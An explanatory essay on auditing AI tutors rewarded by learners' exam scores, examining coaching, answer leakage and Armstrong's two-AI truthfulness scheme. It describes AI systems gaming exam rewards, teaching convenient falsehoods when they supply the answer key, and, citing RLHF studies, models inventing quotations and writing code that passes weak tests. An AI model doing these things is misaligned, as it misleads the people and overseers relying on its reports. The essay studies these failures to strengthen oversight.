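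Reviewers agree more easily on narrow yes-or-no questions than on judgements of quality. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025), two researchers read 50 transcripts and agreed 96 percent of the time on whether a tutor had praised a student and whether a student had made an error. They agreed only 78 percent of the time on how good the praise was and 72 percent on how well the tutor had responded to the error.

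Raw agreement can be misleading when leaks are rare. If two readers each mark 10 percent of messages as leaks at random, they agree on 82 percent of messages by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here 90 percent agreement gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.44. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) cites one guide that labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and a stricter one that labels only values from 0.80 to 0.90 "strong".

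A language model can do most of the reading if people check its work first. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor. Two people with chemistry expertise first coded 166 messages and settled their disagreements. A language model then coded 230 more, and people reviewed every label. When the model coded those 230 messages again with its final instructions, its agreement with the corrected labels averaged a kappa of about 0.8, and the researchers used it to code the remaining sessions.

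They also gave three versions of a tutor the same 150 moments when students were stuck. A version with no special teaching instructions stated the answer in 50.7 percent of its replies, while one told not to give direct answers asked a follow-up question every time. An auditor could replay the same moments to the exam-rewarded AI and the reference AI. Because both would be responding to the same requests for help, any difference in leakage would come from the tutors.

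Codebooks for good teaching may have no category for a new exam trick. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a list of 29 tutoring moves that a research team refined with two education experts over six months. The experts left a message unlabelled if none of the moves applied. An auditor should read a sample of the unlabelled messages, without knowing which teacher wrote them, because a remark such as "the largest option is never right" could easily be among them.

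Readers should also look at more than one message or session at a time. As *Leaks by Installments* (2026) argues, a tutor can disclose an answer over several sessions without revealing much in any of them.

### What each audit can miss

| Distortion | Audit that can find it | What that audit can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer patterns | Style items | Patterns that nobody noticed and that the audit items share |
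| Narrowed content | Content items | Topics missing from the written target as well as the exam |
| Recall drill | Delayed and transfer tests | Shortcuts that learners remember for months and that also work on the new questions |
| Answer leakage | Reading the transcripts | Hints spread over many sessions, or disguised as ordinary questions |

Each audit can catch some of what the others miss. If the AI has found a pattern in the answer options that the auditor missed, the style items may share that pattern, but someone reading the transcripts may notice the AI teaching it. Transcripts alone can't show how much a trick raised scores or whether learners remembered it. Together, the audits are most likely to miss a narrow method that sounds like good teaching, that learners remember for months, and that works on every question the auditor thought to ask.

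### Keeping the audit out of training

Audit items work because the AI has had no chance to adapt its teaching to them. If the developer adds them to the reward, the AI has as much reason to coach students for them as for any other exam question.

Audit items can influence the AI even if nobody trains it on them. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of the AI, each with a true inflation of 12 points, audits them all and releases the one with the lowest measured inflation. If each audit uses two groups of 25 learners, chance alone will typically make that version appear to have only about 5.5 points of inflation. With 142 learners per group, the figure is still only about 9.3. If the versions really do differ, the developer may also choose one whose tricks happen to work on the audit items.

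Audit questions can also reach the AI through conversation logs. If a learner takes the audit and then asks the AI about a question they got wrong, that question enters a transcript that the developer may later use for training. The simplest protection is to end the lessons before the audit and keep anything learners write afterwards out of the training data.

An audit is useful only if the developer acts on its results. If the content items show that learners can't work backwards from a sale price, the developer should add such questions to the exam. Those questions then become routine items, and the auditor has to write new ones in a different form. Koretz and Béguin's design for schools, which rotates several blocks of audit items, could be adapted for this. A developer choosing between versions of the AI teacher can use one block to choose, then measure score inflation in the chosen version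 with an unused block and new learners.

It would be safer for an outside auditor to keep the unused blocks and report only broad results, since the developer can learn something about the questions from every detailed report. A company that uses exam results to sell an AI tutor has much the same conflict of interest as a school system that rewards score gains.

### When experts disagree about the target

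Experts may disagree about whether an AI coaches. In *StudentBench*, expert tutors compared lesson plans on several criteria, including test-taking strategies. Someone who wants the best possible GRE score may consider advice on eliminating wrong options good teaching, while someone who wants to know how well the learner can reason with numbers would call it coaching.

Experts can also agree on what belongs in the target but disagree on how much each part matters. In the percentages example, the AI's learners are 8 points ahead on routine items and 4 points behind on audit items. Assume for the moment that the AI only narrowed its content, so that the routine scores are an accurate measure of forward calculations. If those calculations make up a share w of the target, the AI's overall advantage is

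8w − 4(1 − w) = 12w − 4.

An expert who gives forward calculations half the weight finds the AI 2 points better than the reference teacher, while one who gives them a quarter finds it 1 point worse. The two teachers tie at a weight of one third. Testing more learners wouldn't settle this disagreement, but the auditor can publish separate results for each kind of question, so that a shop training cashiers and a college teaching finance can each apply their own weights.

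## Does a passed exam show that the AI was truthful?

Suppose a mayor asks an AI what will happen if her city builds a flood barrier. The AI explains, the mayor passes an exam on the subject, and she then decides whether to build. There are at least three ways she could pass without having a true picture of the barrier:

- The AI coached her. It told her that the right figure is always the middle one of the three options.
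- The questions left out what matters. She knows how high the water will rise in every district, but no question concerns the sewage that the barrier will trap upstream, and the AI never mentioned it.
- The AI was wrong, and its own forecasts served as the answer key. It expects the barrier to survive a once-in-a-century flood. She learns this, repeats it in the exam and gets the mark, but in fact the barrier would break.

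The AI didn't have to lie in any of these cases. Audit items can expose the coaching, because the mayor can't answer a question that doesn't list options. The sewage problem will be discovered only if somebody thinks to ask about it. Extra questions won't reveal that the barrier is too weak if the AI's forecasts also supply the answers to those questions.

### When the AI's beliefs are the answer key

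An exam marked by the AI's own beliefs measures how well the AI passed those beliefs on. Let a be the share of yes/no questions on which the learner agrees with the AI, and b the share on which the AI is right. The exam mark is then a. If the learner's disagreements with the AI are unrelated to the AI's errors, the share of questions on which the learner is right about the world is

a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b).

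The second term covers the questions on which the AI is wrong and the learner disagrees with it.

| How often the AI is right | Learner's true accuracy with a mark of 70% | Learner's true accuracy with a mark of 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 86% |
| 60% | 54% | 59% |
| 40% | 46% | 41% |

A mark of 95 percent is therefore consistent with a true accuracy of either 86 percent or 41 percent. In the bottom row, the AI is wrong more often than right, so better teaching leaves the learner worse informed. An AI that does well overall could still be in that position on a topic where it makes a systematic mistake.

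*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a real exam of this kind. Four chess grandmasters chose moves in puzzles that illustrated ideas from the play of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, one from 0 to 42 percent and another from 38 to 44. Each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain is one more correct answer. No comparison group tried both sets without studying AlphaZero's moves.

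In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which earned no mark. The score therefore measured agreement with the program. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster and an expert can check its reasoning. One grandmaster who had chosen a more natural bishop move read the calculations and conceded that AlphaZero's move was "clever". The mayor can't check a forecast about her barrier this way.

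### Armstrong's definition of a trustworthy answer

A commenter raised a similar problem under the post in which Armstrong first described his two-AI design. If people don't trust the AI, the commenter wrote, nothing ensures that its explanation or the questions match reality. The AI could explain something easy, and the person would answer every question correctly. If people do trust the AI, they don't need the second one, because the first can check their understanding by asking questions, as any teacher would.

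Armstrong replied that he was trying to define trustworthiness. By his definition, an answer is truthful, or at least informative, if the person who hears it can then answer questions about the subject reasonably well. He added that neither AI chooses the questions, and that both earn their reward when the person's answer is accurate, "or at least accurate-according-to-the-first-AI's-estimate".

The reply deals with part of the objection. Because the questions are fixed, the AI can't switch to an easier subject. The definition also replaces something vague with something people can observe, and it rules out some true but misleading answers. For example, an AI that reports that cancer will end but omits that everyone will be dead fails the test, as long as the question pool includes one about survivors.

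But marking the exam "according to the first AI's estimate" brings the problem back. Armstrong's questions are about what the world would look like if something happened, and nobody knows the answers on the day of the exam. If the AI's estimate is the answer key, people have to trust that estimate before they can learn anything about the world from the mark.

Armstrong's assumption that designers can read the AI's real beliefs from its model is therefore very important. If it holds, the AI has to teach what it believes, but an AI that can influence the answer key may earn more by teaching a convenient falsehood. Suppose the honest account of the flood barrier is complicated, and the mayor answers 70 percent of the questions in line with it. If she were taught a simple false account instead, she might answer 95 percent in line with that. An AI that taught the false account and also supplied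 the answer key would earn more, as the commenter feared.

Designers could avoid this by waiting to see what happens. That works for next month's rainfall, but it is slow for a barrier meant to last a century, and it can't work for plans the city rejects, because nobody finds out how those plans would have turned out. They can partly solve the problem by testing the AI on questions whose answers are already known from other sources, but they then have to assume that it is equally reliable on the rest.

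Even with a perfect answer key, the exam would reward accurate beliefs rather than honest statements. Armstrong asks whether an AI should allow for human biases by giving people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. Suppose the mayor halves any risk she hears about, and the true risk of failure is 10 percent. An AI that tells her 20 percent leaves her with the correct belief, while one that tells her the truth leaves her believing 5 percent. The exam rewards the false statement, which would misinform a colleague who read the conversation and didn't share her bias.

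### Why false assurance is dangerous

A student with an inflated mathematics score usually faces other tests of the same skill, such as a harder course or a job, where teachers or employers may notice the problem. The student's ignorance also rarely endangers anyone else. In Armstrong's scheme, however, the learner is also the overseer who decides whether to go ahead with the AI's plan, and the score is the evidence that they understand the plan well enough to catch a mistake.

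Suppose an AI proposes ten harmful plans. An overseer rejects a harmful plan 90% of the time if they understand it and 20% of the time if they don't. If every passed exam reflects real understanding, one harmful plan goes ahead on average. If half the passes come from coaching instead, the average rises to 4.5.

If there were no exam, overseers who felt lost might ask for a delay or a second opinion, but an inflated pass takes away their reason to ask.

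### Exam marks and approval

Developers more commonly reward language models for human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the second. An AI can gain approval by making people feel that they understand. An exam reward is harder to gain this way if the answer key is sound, because people have to be able to answer the questions.

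In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the story. In another task, a model wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked.

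After the models were trained, people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs, with the share rising from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task. The models had learned to cherry-pick supporting quotations or invent them.

The programming reward was in effect a very small exam. Problems had about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. But to imitate the simple checks that people run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing just the two easiest. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but still contained errors.

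Later work has weakened the evidence from the story task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the opening, which in more than 85 percent of cases didn't contain enough to answer the question. Neither model could tell which answer was right, so the training could reward little except a plausible argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

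They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it didn't become less accurate as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. Wen's group told them it had left the text out deliberately, because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

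They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. The 2024 experiment is still poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Together, the two experiments suggest that a reward favours the truth only when whoever assigns it can check the answer, and an exam likewise favours the truth only when its answer key makes that check possible.

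### Feeling informed

People often can't check whether an AI's answers are right either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 participants saw a different kind of explanation.

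| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer alone | 60% | 54% | n/a |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 57% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference. This conclusion is too strong for their data. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, so it may have helped people somewhat in telling them apart. The difference between any two figures for wrong answers could be due to chance, since each figure is based on about 100 judgements.

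The ratings do show that people can prefer explanations that don't lead to the best exam marks. Participants most often called the one-sided argument helpful, but they judged only 58 percent of answers correctly with it, against about 60 percent with the full reasoning or with arguments on both sides. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged 56 percent of answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 67 percent correctly. Some people may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer. Even so, a developer who rewarded these ratings would train the AI to write explanations that people accept too readily.

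Many studies of explanations measure only how people feel about them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations from a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding of technical charts by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Their trust rose by 0.26 points, apparently because they felt that they understood, so that trust is misplaced if they did not.

### Predicting what the AI will do

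The AI's own output is the right answer key for only one subject, its own behaviour. Researchers can show someone an AI's explanation of its answer, then ask them to predict how the AI would answer a different question. They call an AI's behaviour simulatable if people or other models can predict it this way. Such an exam can show whether an explanation conveys how the AI decides, but not whether the AI's claims about the rest of the world are true.

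*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a large exam of this kind, with GPT-4 as the learner. GPT-4 saw ten questions with another model's answers and estimated the chance that the model would say "yes" to a new question. The questions had no objectively right answer, so GPT-4 couldn't do well just by solving them. Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, including the model's own stated reasons and lists of the words that most influenced its answers.

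On average, GPT-4's predictions were no better with any kind of explanation than with none. For one of the two models studied, the gap between its predictions and the real probabilities, where zero is perfect, was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. Ten people who took part of the exam also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, however. For an artificial model with known rules, a rough description of the rules cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.30, and an exact one cut it to 0.16.

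Newer models seem to explain themselves better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them, using five models as predictors, some of them also among the 18. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points, which is 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement by the formula that Macina and colleagues use for tutoring. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one.

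The exams also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. In *ALMANACS*, GPT-4 had to apply explanations of other cases to new scenarios. Mayne and colleagues asked about a case that differed from the explained one in at most two details, such as a patient's age.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

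Prediction exams can also produce inflated scores. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied models that sort texts into categories, for example by deciding whether a biography describes a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. Language models predicted these decisions, but they could also read the biography and name the profession themselves. On several sets of texts, they matched more than 70 percent of the sorting model's decisions without seeing any explanation or example of its work.

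An earlier version of the exam tried to prevent this by replacing the professions with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It outscored every real method, although it contained no information about how the sorting model made its decisions. Mayne and colleagues' design is less exposed to this kind of answer leakage, because their predictors saw the model's original answer whether or not they also saw the explanation.

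These weaknesses matter more when the mark is used as a reward. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prediction exam to train models to write reasoning that better reflects how they reach their answers. A second model reads a question and the first model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the first model will answer a changed question. The second model is instructed not to assume that the first will be right. An AI rewarded this way could learn to explain itself better, but it could also learn to behave more simply, because an AI that says "no" to everything is easy to predict.

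Developers will probably use models as predictors because they are cheap, but people may learn less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each round. The accuracy of the two model predictors rose far more, by about 15 and 31 points on average, though those averages also include other models' explanations.

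Hong and Roth also read the reasons people gave for their predictions. People predicted accurately when the explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 then applied to the new question, and poorly when a vivid detail seemed important but didn't affect GPT-4's answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. It didn't, and the participant had predicted its answer correctly before reading the explanation.
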